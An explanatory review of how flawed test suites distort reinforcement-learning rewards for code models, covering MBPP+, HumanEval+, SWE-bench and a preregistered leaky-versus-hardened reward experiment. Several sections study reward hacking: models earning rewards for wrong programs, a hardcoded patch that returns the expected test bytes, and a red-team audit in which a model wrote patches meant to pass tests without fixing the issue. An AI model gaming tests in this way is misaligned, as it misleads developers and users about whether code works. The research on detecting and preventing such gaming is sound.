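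The size of the partial credit made little difference when Zhang and colleagues varied its factor between 0.05 and 0.20. This may be because GRPO divides differences in reward by the group's standard deviation. When no program in a group passes every test and each passes at least one, doubling the factor doubles both the differences and the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same.

### What partial credit can reinforce

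This normalization can also turn a small reward for a wrong program into a large advantage. Suppose the leap-year suite tests the years 2023, 2024, 2000 and 1900. Program B passes three of the four tests, while a program that always returns False passes two. In a group with one program B and seven programs that always return False, program B gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a correct program would get under a pass-or-fail reward if it were the only one in the group to pass.

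Learning program B may be a useful step, since B is closer to correct than a program that always returns False. It may also teach the model to ignore the century rule. Partial credit can't distinguish program B from a correct program that fails one bad test, because each has passed more tests than the rest of its group.

The risk is greatest on hard problems, where groups often contain no program that passes every test. If 20% of a model's attempts pass, about 17% of groups of eight will have no passing program, compared with 0.4% if half pass. Zhang and colleagues left out problems that the model rarely solved before training, so their results provide little evidence about partial credit on harder problems.

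The Meta researchers saw a large loss of correctness from another kind of partial credit. In one of their experiments on speed, Qwen 2.5 7B wrote 35.8% correct programs when trained with a reward that gave fast programs some credit even if they were wrong, compared with 46.2% when the reward required programs to be both correct and fast. The credit was for speed, not for passing some of the correctness tests, so the result doesn't transfer directly to RobustTests. But it shows that a model can learn to get the easier part of a reward at the expense of correctness.

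### Slow programs and time limits

Time limits can cause both kinds of error. In HardTests, small inputs let slow programs pass, and a tight limit can reject correct ones. A contest problem's time limit is part of the task, so a program that exceeds it on a valid input is wrong even if its output would be right.

In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues use the term "slow positives" for correct but inefficient programs that weak tests accept, and count them separately from programs that give wrong answers. Their system, also called Themis, generates tests for contest problems and uses language models of different sizes to imitate programmers of different skill. For the same problem, an expert's program might take time proportional to the length of the input, while a beginner's takes time proportional to its square. When Themis reduces a suite to about 20 tests, it keeps the longest inputs because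 they are most likely to expose the slower program.

Themis drops inputs that the reference solution can't process in time, to avoid impossible tests. Correct programs that are slower than the reference may still time out. The tests for train/67 used only inputs on which at least two solutions agreed, yet 15 of the 17 solutions labeled correct failed them.

Ye and colleagues report that their best full suites catch 95.6% of wrong programs and the reduced ones 94.7%, compared with 89.3% for the original TACO tests. They don't measure how many correct programs the suites reject, and a suite that rejected every program would score 100%. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct solved 20.1% of LiveCodeBench problems after training with the reduced suites and 18.7% after training with TACO's tests. Ye and colleagues don't count slow positives separately, so it isn't clear whether catching slow programs contributed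 to the gain.

DMC-Optim uses small inputs to test correctness and large ones to measure speed. Its correctness score allows a program to time out on the large inputs, but not to crash or give a wrong output. This avoids rejecting slow but correct programs, but it also accepts some programs that a contest would reject. The original tests caught few slow programs, since human solutions took more than a second on only 0.42% of those tests.

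Measured times also vary from run to run. When the Meta researchers reran unchanged programs on the machines that were training the model, a program's speed rank among human solutions shifted by 41.2 percentile points on average. They moved the tests to a separate cluster, where programs don't compete with training for processor time. Without such isolation, a correct program close to the time limit may pass on one attempt and fail on the next, so this error is at least partly random, unlike most errors in a test suite.

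## Training on MBPP's original tests or on its extra tests

Most of the experiments on contest problems trained a model only once with each test suite, so differences of a point or two could be chance. Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, from July 2026, uses smaller models and shorter tasks, but it repeats each comparison five times and sets the criteria for success in advance. For the same MBPP tasks, it compares a reward based on the original tests, about three per task, with one based on the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per task.

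Researchers still use the original tests as a reward. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026), for example, describes GRPO training on 311 tasks from a hand-checked version of MBPP. The reward for each program is the share of the task's own tests it passes, minus a penalty for crashes and timeouts.

### Five runs with each reward

Zhang divided the 378 MBPP+ tasks at random into 250 for training and 128 for evaluation, and added the 164 HumanEval+ tasks to the evaluation. The main model is Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small code model. Zhang trained it with GRPO for 400 steps, in groups of eight rollouts and without a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Five runs used the original tests for the reward and five used the extra tests, with the same tasks, random seeds and amount of computation. Zhang calls the runs with the original tests the leaky arm and those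 with the extra tests the hardened arm.

The published counts fit 6,400 rollouts per run, or 800 groups. With 250 training tasks, each task came up only about three times.

Every 100 steps, Zhang had the model write eight programs for each of the 292 held-out tasks, scored them with the extra tests, and averaged the pass rates.

Zhang preregistered the experiment, writing down the plan before collecting the data. The plan fixed how the tasks would be divided, the number of runs and steps, and the largest acceptable loss. This makes it harder to choose a favorable criterion after seeing the results. Zhang later repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B, again completing the plan before the runs began.

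### The extra tests replaced the original ones

EvalPlus normally requires a program to pass both the original and the extra tests. Zhang's second reward required only the extra tests. For 313 of the 378 tasks, the two sets share no tests, so switching to the extra tests replaced every test in the reward.

Replacing the old tests, unlike adding to them, can let through programs that the old suite rejected. In the leap-year task, for example, a program that treats every century year as a common year fails a test on 2000 but passes if a test on 1900 replaces it.

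Such cases were rare in the experiment. Over all 21 runs that used the extra tests, including some longer ones, 987 of the 70,431 rewarded programs (1.4%) failed the original tests. Requiring programs to pass both sets of tests would have withheld those rewards. The 987 programs came from only 25 tasks, so the effect on a particular task could be larger.

The choice also affects the evaluation, which left out the original tests. For DeepSeek and Llama, Zhang still had the individual programs and rescored them with both sets of tests. Pass rates fell by 0.2 to 0.9 points, but the difference between the two rewards changed by at most about 0.1 points. The remaining records for Qwen, the main model, were insufficient for this check.

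A reward that required code to pass both sets of tests would probably have given similar average results, but the experiment measures the effect of replacing one set with the other, not of adding tests to a set.

### The held-out result

After 400 steps, the Qwen runs with the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher on the held-out tasks than those with the original tests. The 90% confidence interval for the difference is −0.42 to 0.74 points.

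An ordinary significance test would find no difference here, but a small experiment can easily miss a real one. Zhang therefore used a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to check, for example, whether a cheaper drug works almost as well as the standard one. They start by assuming that the cheaper drug is worse by at least a fixed margin, and reject that assumption only if the data are strong enough evidence against it. In this experiment, the starting assumption was that training on the original tests is at least 1.5 points worse than training on the extra tests.

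The data refuted it. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the loss from using the original tests is 0.75 points, half the margin. Zhang calculated the bound in six ways, and the highest value was 1.07 points. The two rewards may still differ in quality, because Zhang states that the experiment can't reliably detect differences between about 0.2 and 1.5 points.

Whether a loss of up to 0.75 points is small depends on how much the model gained from training. Both sets of runs beat the untrained model by 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+, or about 2 points over all 292 tasks. The measured difference of 0.20 points is a tenth of that gain, the upper bound of 0.75 is more than a third of it, and the margin is about three quarters of it. If the upper bound had been just under the margin, the original tests would still have met this criterion, even though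 the data couldn't rule out that training on them lost most of the gain.

### What happened to the training reward

The two rewards looked much further apart during training. The share of programs that earned a reward was 8.37 percentage points higher in the original-test runs than in the extra-test runs. Someone who saw only the reward might conclude that the original tests produced the better model.

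Nearly all of this difference comes from programs that pass the original tests but fail at least one extra test. Zhang calls these programs false positives, but "disputed programs" is more accurate because some are correct and fail because an extra test is wrong. A later audit found that about half of the disputed programs from Qwen were incorrect.

The table divides the training rollouts accordingly. All figures are percentages of all rollouts, and some of them follow from the published counts.

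| Model | Original-test runs: rewarded | Of these, pass the extra tests too | Of these, disputed | Extra-test runs: rewarded | Difference in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 58.8 | 50.0 | 8.8 | 50.4 | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 43.5 | 36.8 | 6.7 | 37.0 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 42.3 | 35.5 | 6.8 | 36.3 | 6.0 |

(One passage in the paper describes Qwen's 8.8% as a share of the rewarded programs. The counts fit a share of all rollouts. Disputed programs made up about 15% of the rewarded ones.)

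The third and fifth columns are almost equal. Even on the training tasks, models rewarded for passing the extra tests passed them hardly more often than models that had never been trained on them. The extra-test runs had learned little that the others hadn't, so the small difference on held-out tasks doesn't seem to come from a failure to generalize. These averages understate any difference that developed by the end of training, because they include the early steps, when the models were still nearly identical. Training also visited each task only about three times, which left little time for a difference to develop.

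Zhang concludes that developers should measure progress on tasks the model has not trained on. That is sensible, but developers also need different tests to remove the inflation from the score. The original tests accept disputed programs on 47 of the 128 held-out MBPP tasks, so they would inflate the score there too.

### Finding the weak suites before training

Before training the model, Zhang had it write 16 programs for each task and ran them against both sets of tests. A task's leakiness is the percentage of programs that fail at least one extra test, among those that pass the original tests. If ten of the 16 pass the original tests and four of those ten fail an extra test, the leakiness is 40%. If none of the 16 passes the original tests, the task gets no leakiness score.

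This score predicted on which tasks disputed programs would earn rewards during training. Across the 216 tasks with enough rewarded programs, the Spearman correlation between the score and disputed programs' rewards was 0.80. A Spearman correlation compares rankings and equals 1 when both measures put the tasks in the same order. The correlation was still 0.79 when Zhang controlled for task difficulty.

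The check found at least one disputed program on 77 of the 250 training tasks. On these flagged tasks, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were disputed, compared with 2.1% on the others.

Some of the correlation is expected, because both measures use the same two sets of tests and start from the same model. But if training had spread new kinds of errors, the correlation would have been lower, because the rewards for disputed programs would have moved to other tasks. Instead, the model kept making its mistakes on the same tasks. The overall share of passing programs that were disputed also stayed about the same, at 15.3% before training and about 15% during it.

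An unflagged task may still have a weak test suite. The median unflagged task was checked with 14 passing programs. If 5% of the passing programs on a task are disputed, a sample of 14 contains none of them about half the time. Training rollouts later included disputed programs on 74 previously unflagged tasks, but these added little to the total.

The disputed programs are concentrated in certain tasks, so developers can repair the worst test suites first. Fixing the 18 worst would remove about half of the rewards for disputed programs. On some of these tasks, the extra tests need fixing instead, so developers have to read the programs and both sets of tests before deciding which tests to change.

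The check needs no training, but it requires 4,000 programs and a second, stricter set of tests. An entire run of this experiment used only 6,400 rollouts, though 4,000 programs would be a much smaller part of a large training run. Developers who already have a stricter set could use it as the reward, so the check is most useful for deciding which suites to inspect or for choosing between two sets that both contain errors.

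### Two more models

Under the replication plan, DeepSeek was the deciding model. The training-side results replicated in both DeepSeek and Llama. Ranges in brackets are 90% confidence intervals.

| Model | Correlation between leakiness and rewards for disputed programs | Share of disputed programs: flagged minus other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0.80 | 43.8 points (43.1 to 44.6) |
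| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 0.81 | 45.6 points (43.7 to 47.6) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.70 | 34.4 points (32.5 to 36.4) |

The models also tend to have trouble on the same tasks. The leakiness scores from any two of them correlate at 0.69 to 0.75, so a repaired suite is likely to help with more than one model.

The held-out results are less uniform. DeepSeek stayed within the 1.5-point margin, but Zhang calls its overall result mixed because the plan also included a prediction that the share of disputed programs would stay flat. DeepSeek's share fell slightly, a change in the harmless direction. Llama's results varied more from run to run. On the held-out MBPP tasks alone, the upper bound on its loss was above 1.5 points, so the experiment can't rule out a loss of that size on the kind of task Llama trained on.

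### Does the problem grow with more training?

Persistent false positives could become more harmful over time, since each update that rewards a wrong program makes that program more common. This matters most in groups where every passing program is disputed, because the update then promotes only disputed programs. Such groups made up 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program for Qwen, 13.7% for DeepSeek and 13.9% for Llama.

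These shares did not grow over 400 steps. To see whether 400 steps were too few, Zhang trained DeepSeek and Llama again from the start for 800 steps, with three runs per reward. The average trend was close to zero for both, at about −0.01 percentage points per 100 steps. The share of rollouts that passed both sets of tests kept rising, so the models were still learning.

The evidence is stronger for DeepSeek. Its runs had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps, or about 3.4 points over the whole run. Llama's runs had about a 37% chance of detecting a rise of about 4 points. Zhang did not extend the Qwen runs, and all the longer runs used the same 250 tasks.

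We would expect a stable share if correct programs and wrong programs that pass became more common by the same factor, as in the leap-year example. Fresh samples from the untrained models also suggest that training selected existing errors rather than creating new ones. Zhang looked at 11 tasks where a characteristic wrong output kept earning rewards. On nine of them, that output was at least as common among the untrained models' disputed programs as among the trained models'.

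There were also few correct programs for the disputed ones to displace. On tasks where every passing program in the check was disputed, only 14.9% of the groups with both passing and failing programs contained a program that passed both sets of tests, compared with 98.8% on tasks with a leakiness of zero. Better tests would have withheld the reward on the leaky tasks, but most of those groups had no correct program to reward instead.

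### Held-out tasks with weak original tests

Zhang looked separately at the 47 held-out MBPP tasks with a leakiness above zero, because an average over 292 tasks can hide a larger loss on some of them. If training on weak tests leads a model to write code that ignores rare cases, the loss should appear on these tasks, where the extra tests catch such mistakes.

On these tasks, the Qwen runs with the extra tests finished 1.60 points ahead (90% interval 0.37 to 2.82), and they were ahead for all five seeds. On the other 81 MBPP tasks, there was practically no difference. These figures imply a lead of about 0.6 points on held-out MBPP tasks and none on HumanEval+. The overall average is only 0.20 points partly because HumanEval+ supplies more than half of the tasks.

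There are good reasons not to rely on this result. Zhang chose the comparison after seeing the data. Five tasks account for 60% of the difference, and without them the interval includes zero. Zhang also tried 106 ways of defining the group of weakly tested tasks and adjusted the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the reward had no real effect) to account for this. The adjusted p-value was about 0.09 under two methods and 0.39 under a third, all above the usual limit of 0.05.

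Among the other models, DeepSeek's runs with the extra tests finished 1.39 points behind its runs with the original tests on the weakly tested tasks. Llama's runs with the extra tests finished ahead, but the difference could easily be chance. If training on the original tests makes models generally neglect rare cases, the effect was too small or too inconsistent for this experiment to establish.

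The tasks with the weakest test suites provided almost no evidence about which reward was better. The two sets of Qwen runs had the same score on the 20 held-out tasks with a leakiness above 50%, but the untrained model had never passed the extra tests on 17 of them. If a model can't solve a task before or after training, its result on that task is the same under either reward.

### Scoring with the kind of test that paid one side

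The evaluation used tests from MBPP+ and HumanEval+, and the same developers generated both. If the models trained on the extra tests learned patterns in the generated tests rather than better programming, the evaluation overstates how useful the extra tests are as a reward.

Mistakes in the extra tests could have the opposite effect. If an extra test rejects every correct program for a held-out task, both sets of runs fail that task, which hides any difference between them. Mistakes in the extra tests used for training affected only the runs trained on them, which lost rewards for correct programs. The experiment therefore compared a suite that wrongly accepts many programs with one that wrongly rejects some. A corrected version of the extra tests might have done better than either.

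Having people judge a sample of held-out programs without knowing which reward was used in training would help with both problems. Zhang judged the disputed programs from training, but the held-out scores come only from tests.

### Larger models and longer tasks

Zhang limits the conclusion to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short tasks and a few hundred training steps. Larger models might find wrong solutions that small ones never try, and longer tasks offer more opportunities for shortcuts. Two later experiments trained larger models to fix bugs in real software repositories, and their results support different conclusions.

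Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, trained a model with 9 billion parameters on 512 tasks, with three runs per reward. They added tests to 143 of the tasks to catch wrong patches. On those tests, the training reward fell by about 13 points. To find out why, they regraded patches from the runs without the new tests, this time including those tests, and the reward fell by about as much. In the two runs that allowed a comparison, the model trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often. Its held-out scores changed by −0.1 points on one benchmark and +1.1 on another, well within the variation between runs.

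This closely resembles the result on MBPP. Stricter tests removed the inflation from the reward but barely changed what the model learned. However, the new tests caught only a quarter of the wrong patches in a sample, so most false positives still earned rewards.

In *Arctic-SWE*, by contrast, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a clear gain. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 4,889 tasks, once with the original tests and once with strengthened ones. After 200 steps, the model trained with the strengthened tests solved 59.1% of the held-out problems, while the other never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps. The held-out problems came with their own tests, so the evaluation didn't favor the strengthened suite the way Zhang's may have.

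The choice of tasks may explain much of the disagreement. Liu, Wang and colleagues selected only tasks whose original tests had accepted a plausible wrong patch. In Zhang's experiment, fewer than a third of the training tasks were flagged, so the average reward changed less.

Their training system also dropped a task permanently once all eight attempts in a group had passed. With weak tests, eight wrong patches that pass can remove a task the model could still learn from. By step 250, the system had dropped 40.9% of the tasks under the original tests and 29.0% under the strengthened ones. Zhang's runs kept all 250 tasks throughout, so false positives couldn't remove tasks there. The difference of at least 3.6 points may be partly due to chance, since it appears to come from a single run with each set of tests.

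## Are the programs that fail the extra tests really wrong?

In the five Qwen runs on MBPP's original tests, 2,821 programs earned a reward but failed at least one extra test. Zhang audited all of them and verified that 1,342 (47.57%) were wrong. Zhang attributed most of the other failures to a bad test, an unclear task or a time limit.

### How the audit worked

Zhang first planned to check only small samples, but this failed twice. In a blind review of 24 disputed programs, eight verdicts turned on peculiarities of the tests. In a review of 20 programs already classed as wrong, closer inspection overturned six. Zhang then wrote rules for individual tasks and applied them to every disputed program. The rules excuse a failure for one of four reasons:

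- The test expects a wrong output.
- The test's input breaks the task's own conditions.
- The reference solution follows a convention that the task doesn't state.
- The program runs out of time or another resource on a large input.

A program that also fails a valid test still counts as wrong.

Language models wrote much of the analysis code, but Zhang made and signed every ruling, so the share of wrong programs depends on one person's judgment. The scripts would not calculate that share without the signed file.

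Zhang also warns against assuming that a task's extra tests are broken just because no program from any run passes them. They may be broken, but the model may also make the same mistake in every run. The filters for DMC-Optim rely on a similar pattern, but they apply it to solutions by different people, whose mistakes probably overlap less.

### How many were wrong

The share of programs judged wrong fell as Zhang revised the rules, from 68.84% (1,942 programs) to 59.91% (1,690) and then to 47.57%. New rules could only remove programs from this group. Zhang trusts the last figure most because each revision weakened the paper's own claim. But the steady fall suggests that another round of review might remove more programs. The rules could also be too lenient, since one of them removes a program whenever the reference solution conflicts with a defensible reading of the task.

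| Model | Disputed programs | Verified wrong | Share | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 2,821 | 1,342 | 47.57% | 36.4 to 60.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 2,151 | 976 | 45.37% | 43.20 to 47.52 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,176 | 1,366 | 62.78% | 61.78 to 63.75 |

The intervals are not comparable. Qwen's is a 95% interval that accounts for the choice of tasks, and it is wide because a ruling on one task can determine how almost a hundred programs are judged. The other two are 90% intervals that cover only the variation between training runs. Llama's higher share may partly reflect a less thorough audit. In 9.3% of Llama's failures, the extracted code wasn't valid Python.

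Two rows of Zhang's table contradict the paper's claim that other ways of calculating Qwen's share stay within two points of 47.57%. Leaving out the programs that the audit couldn't resolve gives 49.81%, just outside that range. Counting every task equally, however many disputed programs it has, gives 80.8%, so on a typical task most disputed programs really are wrong. The excused programs come mainly from a minority of tasks on which the model wrote many disputed programs.

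### What happened to the rest

The other 1,479 Qwen programs are not all correct. The 49.81% share, which excludes unresolved cases, implies that 127 programs, or 4.5% of the total, were unresolved. The paper gives no totals for the four excuses, but it describes five tasks.

| Task | Problem | Disputed programs | Excused or unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 806, longest run of capital letters | Wrong expected outputs | Not stated | All but 5 |
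| 267, sum of squares | Invalid inputs | 97 | 97 |
| 639, filtering a list of names | Condition missing from the task | 73 | 73 |
| 771, balanced brackets | Answer not defined by the task | 81 | 60 |
| 781 | Time limit on large inputs | 78 | 76 |

Tasks 806 and 267 have faulty tests. Task 267's contract requires the input to be a whole number, but three of its tests use decimal values such as 1000000.0. A program that counts up to that number crashes because Python doesn't accept a decimal there. The reference solution doesn't crash because it uses a formula instead. This is the same error as in the leap-year example's test on the year 1200, and it got through even though the task had a contract.

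On task 639, a program must remove names that start with a lowercase letter. The reference solution also removes names with a capital letter after the first letter, so it drops "McDonald", which should be kept according to the task. Programs that follow the task as written fail 38 of the 111 extra tests. Zhang classifies this as a matter of convention, but it is arguably an error in the reference solution.

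Task 781 is different because its excused programs are correct but slow. Zhang doesn't treat speed as part of the task here, though it would be in a contest.

### A correct program that fails

Task 806 asks for the length of the longest run of capital letters in a text. The following function reproduces the mistake in its reference solution in simplified form:

```python
def reference(text):
    count = longest = 0
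    for letter in text:
        if letter.isupper():
            count += 1
        else:
            longest = count    # should be max(longest, count)
            count = 0
    return count or longest
```

For the text "Aaa", the function should return 1, but it returns 0. It counts one capital letter, then at the first lowercase "a" it stores 1 as the longest run and resets the count. At the second "a" it overwrites the 1 with 0. It returns 0 for every text that ends in two lowercase letters.

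As a result, 48 of the 102 extra tests have the wrong expected answer. If the reward depends on passing all the extra tests, a correct program can never earn it on this task, but a program with the same mistake can. MBPP's original three tests accept correct programs, so switching to the extra tests made the reward worse on this task.

### One task with both kinds of failure

A program for task 771 must decide whether the brackets in an expression are balanced. One extra test uses an empty expression, and the task doesn't say whether that counts as balanced. The test accepts only the answer that the reference solution happens to return. Of the 81 disputed programs, 60 fail only this test, so the audit doesn't count them as wrong.

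The remaining 21 programs fail other tests and count as wrong. Zhang doesn't print them, but a mistake of this kind is easy to construct. Suppose a program only checks that each type of bracket has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. It gives the right answer as long as every unbalanced expression in the tests has a bracket missing. But it also accepts `([)]`, where the counts match but the pairs overlap, so a test with that input would catch a real error.

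The results don't distinguish between the 81 programs, though 60 of them may be correct and lose the reward just for failing the one test on an empty text. Removing that test would keep the other, useful tests.

### What the share does not measure

The audit covers only the programs on which the two sets of tests disagree, and about half of those are wrong. Most correct programs pass both sets and never enter the audit, as the breakdown of Qwen's 32,000 rollouts shows. The extra tests therefore reject fewer than half of all correct programs.

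| Result | Programs | Share of all rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Fail the original tests | 13,189 | 41.2% |
| Pass both sets | 15,990 | 50.0% |
| Disputed, verified wrong | 1,342 | 4.2% |
| Disputed, excused or unresolved | 1,479 | 4.6% |

A rough estimate of the error rates rests on three assumptions: programs that pass both sets of tests are correct, programs that fail the original tests are wrong, and disputed programs are correct unless the audit found them wrong. On these assumptions, the extra tests reject 1,479 of 17,469 correct programs, a false negative rate of 8.5%. The audit's figure of 52% is much higher because it is the share of correct programs among the disputed ones only. The original tests accept 1,342 of 14,531 wrong programs, a false positive rate of 9.2%.

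Youden's index is then 0.91 for the original tests and 0.92 for the extra tests. By this measure, switching to the extra tests reduced one kind of error but increased the other by about as much, which may help explain why the two rewards led to such similar scores on held-out tasks. But both estimates are biased upward, because nobody checked the programs that pass both suites. The index also treats errors as random, which probably understates the harm of wrongly accepted programs.

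Of the programs rewarded by the original tests, about 15% failed the extra tests, but only 7% were verified as wrong.

### Corrections to MBPP+ and HumanEval+

EvalPlus users had reported errors in MBPP+ before the audit. Zhang cites issue 210 (2024, on task 459) and issue 301 (2026, on task 102) in the project's issue tracker as examples of wrong reference solutions and wrong tests.

In June 2024, EvalPlus improved the reference solutions for tasks 102, 459 and 559. Task 459 is to remove capital letters from a text. Task 102 is to convert a name such as `python_program` to camel case, which marks the start of a new word with a capital letter instead of an underscore. The corrected solution for task 102 returns `pythonProgram`. Some programmers also capitalize the first letter, and a program that returns `PythonProgram` would fail a test based on this solution. The task doesn't specify which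 form to use, so correcting the reference solution can't settle which is right, and the 2026 issue shows that the task remained in dispute.

HumanEval+ also needed repeated repairs. The EvalPlus release notes list four rounds of fixes to its contracts, inputs or expected outputs, and task 32 appears in three of them. The version Zhang used came out in October 2024, after all these corrections, and still contained the faulty tests for task 806.

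### Did training teach the model to exploit the tests?

Training could lead to rewards for wrong programs in two ways. It could make the model's existing mistakes more common, which Zhang calls selection, or it could teach the model new ways to pass the tests without solving the task. Zhang's evidence favors selection.

Disputed programs made up 14.5% of Qwen's rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, and the trend is compatible with no change. If Qwen were learning a new trick, this share should rise during training, because learning takes time. The disputed programs also kept coming from the same tasks. The correlation between a task's leakiness before training and its share of disputed programs was 0.77 early in training and 0.76 late.

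Only about half of the disputed programs are wrong, so a fall in the other half could mask a rise in wrong programs. Zhang therefore repeated the analysis using only programs verified as wrong. Their share was about 7%, and the data are consistent with a rise of at most about 1 percentage point over the whole run.

Passing programs became more common in every run. With a constant share of them wrong, wrong programs that passed became more common too, and selection still reinforces those errors.

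On task 771, which supplied the largest persistent group of disputed programs, Zhang counts 55 verified wrong programs, all different. A model that had learned one successful trick would probably have repeated it. A search of all three models' disputed programs also found no typical signs of cheating.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Elsewhere in the paper, the audit of the same task lists only 21 verified wrong programs, and Zhang doesn't explain the difference. The 55 may include programs from the other two models or come from an earlier version of the rules. A model can also learn one mistaken idea and express it in many different programs, so the variety of the programs doesn't rule out learning.

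The most direct check is to look for the same errors before training. As described above, the untrained models' disputed programs showed the characteristic output at least as often as the trained models' did on nine of 11 tasks, averaged over the three models. The count falls to seven if Zhang pools all their programs, and rises to ten if Zhang leaves out cases with fewer than five disputed programs.

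However, five of the 11 tasks appear in the table of excused programs above. On tasks 267 and 639, the audit found no wrong programs, so the "wrong" output there comes from acceptable code. These five tasks are weak evidence about how a model acquires bugs. Five of the other six support selection. The exception is task 435, where the output's share rose from 77.8% to 89.7%.

Training might have favored disputed programs too slightly to visibly change the models' behavior. For DeepSeek and Llama, Zhang compared how much training raised the per-token log-probability of disputed and correct programs. Disputed programs were 24 to 29 tokens longer, which distorts the comparison. Among programs of similar length, DeepSeek showed no extra increase for disputed programs under any matching method, and Llama showed none under one method.

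The smallest difference this test could detect was about 0.001 to 0.0024 nats per token (a nat is a unit of log-probability). A difference of 0.0024 would make a 100-token program about 27% more probable than a comparable correct one, so the test can't rule out a modest preference.

### What would count against selection

According to Zhang, two results from longer runs or larger models would contradict this explanation: disputed programs earning a growing number of rewards, or being the only passing programs in a growing share of groups. The 800-step runs showed no growth in that share. Disputed programs did become more common among all of Llama's rollouts, by 0.155 points per 100 steps by one estimate. Most of the rise came early, while passing programs in general were becoming more common, and by another method of estimation it could be chance.

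Selection would also be a weaker explanation if a trained model often made an error that never appeared in large samples from the untrained one, or used the same trick on many unrelated tasks, as the models of Egashira and colleagues did with the word "python". The results fit selection, but the models had little opportunity to learn anything else, because a gap in MBPP's tests usually helps on only one task and each 400-step run used each task only about three times.

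### Can a language model find the wrong programs?

If a strong model could recognize wrong programs by reading them, developers could review disputed programs faster. In an exploratory study separate from the main experiment, Zhang asked GPT-5.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro to estimate whether a program was correct without running it.

The table shows each judge's AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong program as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

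| Judge | Programs by the small models | Programs by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Programs by MiMo-v2.5-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| MiMo-v2.5-Pro | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

The judges did well on the small models' code, where GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro clearly did better than a method that looks only at program length. All three did much worse on the stronger models' code.

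DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro each scored slightly higher on their own programs than the other model did on the same programs. In the comparison that Zhang planned in advance, the difference could be due to chance, so it doesn't show whether models tend to overlook their own mistakes.

Wrong labels may explain some of the drop. For the small models, the judges had to find programs that the audit had verified as wrong. For the stronger models, Zhang describes only the results of the two sets of tests, not an audit. If a bad test rejected a correct program, a good judge would rate that program as correct and get a lower score. A judge with an AUC of 0.90 on real errors would score only about 0.62 if 70% of the programs labeled wrong were in fact correct. The true proportion is unknown, but on 47 of the 65 tasks where DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote disputed programs, every program that passed the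 original tests failed the extra ones. Either a faulty extra test or a mistake that the model makes every time would produce that pattern.

The scores may be unreliable even for the small models' code, because GPT-5.6 had previously reviewed files from Zhang's project. Zhang excluded the six tasks it was known to have seen, but couldn't rule out that it remembered others. Its scores on the stronger models' programs also come from a single session. Zhang limits the findings to these models and to MBPP, where programs are short enough to check by reading.

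## SWE-bench and R2E-Gym: wrong patches accepted, correct patches rejected

Checking a solution by hand takes much longer when the task comes from a whole software project. Such tasks are meant for coding agents, language models that can browse and edit files and run commands. The best-known collection is SWE-bench, released in 2023 and drawn from 12 open-source Python projects.

Each SWE-bench task gives the model an issue (a bug report or a request for a change) and a copy of the project's code from before the fix. The model has to write a patch, a set of edits that resolves the issue. The developers' own fix is called the gold patch. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), two sets of tests then grade the model's patch. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. The regression tests pass both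 before and after the fix, and catch patches that break something else. The patch must pass both sets, which the model is not shown. R2E-Gym is a collection of several thousand similar tasks made for training.

Developers who build such collections normally check that the fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the gold patch. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that this check shows that the tests distinguish those two versions of the code, but not what result they would give for any other patch.

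### Too weak and too specific at once

The person who writes these tests usually knows the fix already and only wants to confirm that it works. One example may be enough for that, so the tests can accept wrong patches that handle only that example. The same suite can also check for names or messages that appear in the gold patch but not in the issue, and then it rejects correct patches that differ in those details.

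One SWE-bench task, django-11133, shows the first fault. Django, a framework for websites, mishandled web responses whose content was a `memoryview`, a Python object that gives access to raw bytes. The gold patch converts the object with `bytes(value)`. These are three other patches that passed the tests, in simplified form:

```python
def patch_1(value):
    return b"memoryview"

def patch_2(value):
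    return value.tobytes().decode("utf-8").encode("utf-8")

def patch_3(value):
    return value.tobytes()
```

Patch 1 returns the bytes the test expects, whatever the input. Patch 2 works for text but crashes on other binary data, the case the issue is about. Patch 3 is correct. All three would earn the same reward.

OpenAI gives pylint-4551 as an example of the second fault. The issue is a request for a diagram tool to use type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The gold patch adds a function named `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it by that name, although the name does not appear in the issue. A correct patch that uses another name fails with an import error before any of the tests in that file run.

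Correct patches often differ from the developers' version. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 patches judged correct. Of these, 45 differed from the developers' code, and some changed a different part of the program.

### How many tasks accept a wrong patch

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a language model write patches meant to pass a task's tests without properly fixing the issue, then ran them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI chose in 2024 after software engineers had reviewed 1,699. In the first version of the paper, from June 2026, at least one such patch passed on 14 of 49 tasks.

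A patch can pass such an attack and still be correct. On the 14 tasks, 25 patches had passed. Rajan later compared them with the gold patches, first by their changed lines and then by running both on the same inputs. Seven were identical or equivalent to the gold patch. On three of the tasks, these were the only patches that had passed, so the current version, from November 2026, counts 11 tasks. The count falls further under stricter definitions of a wrong patch.

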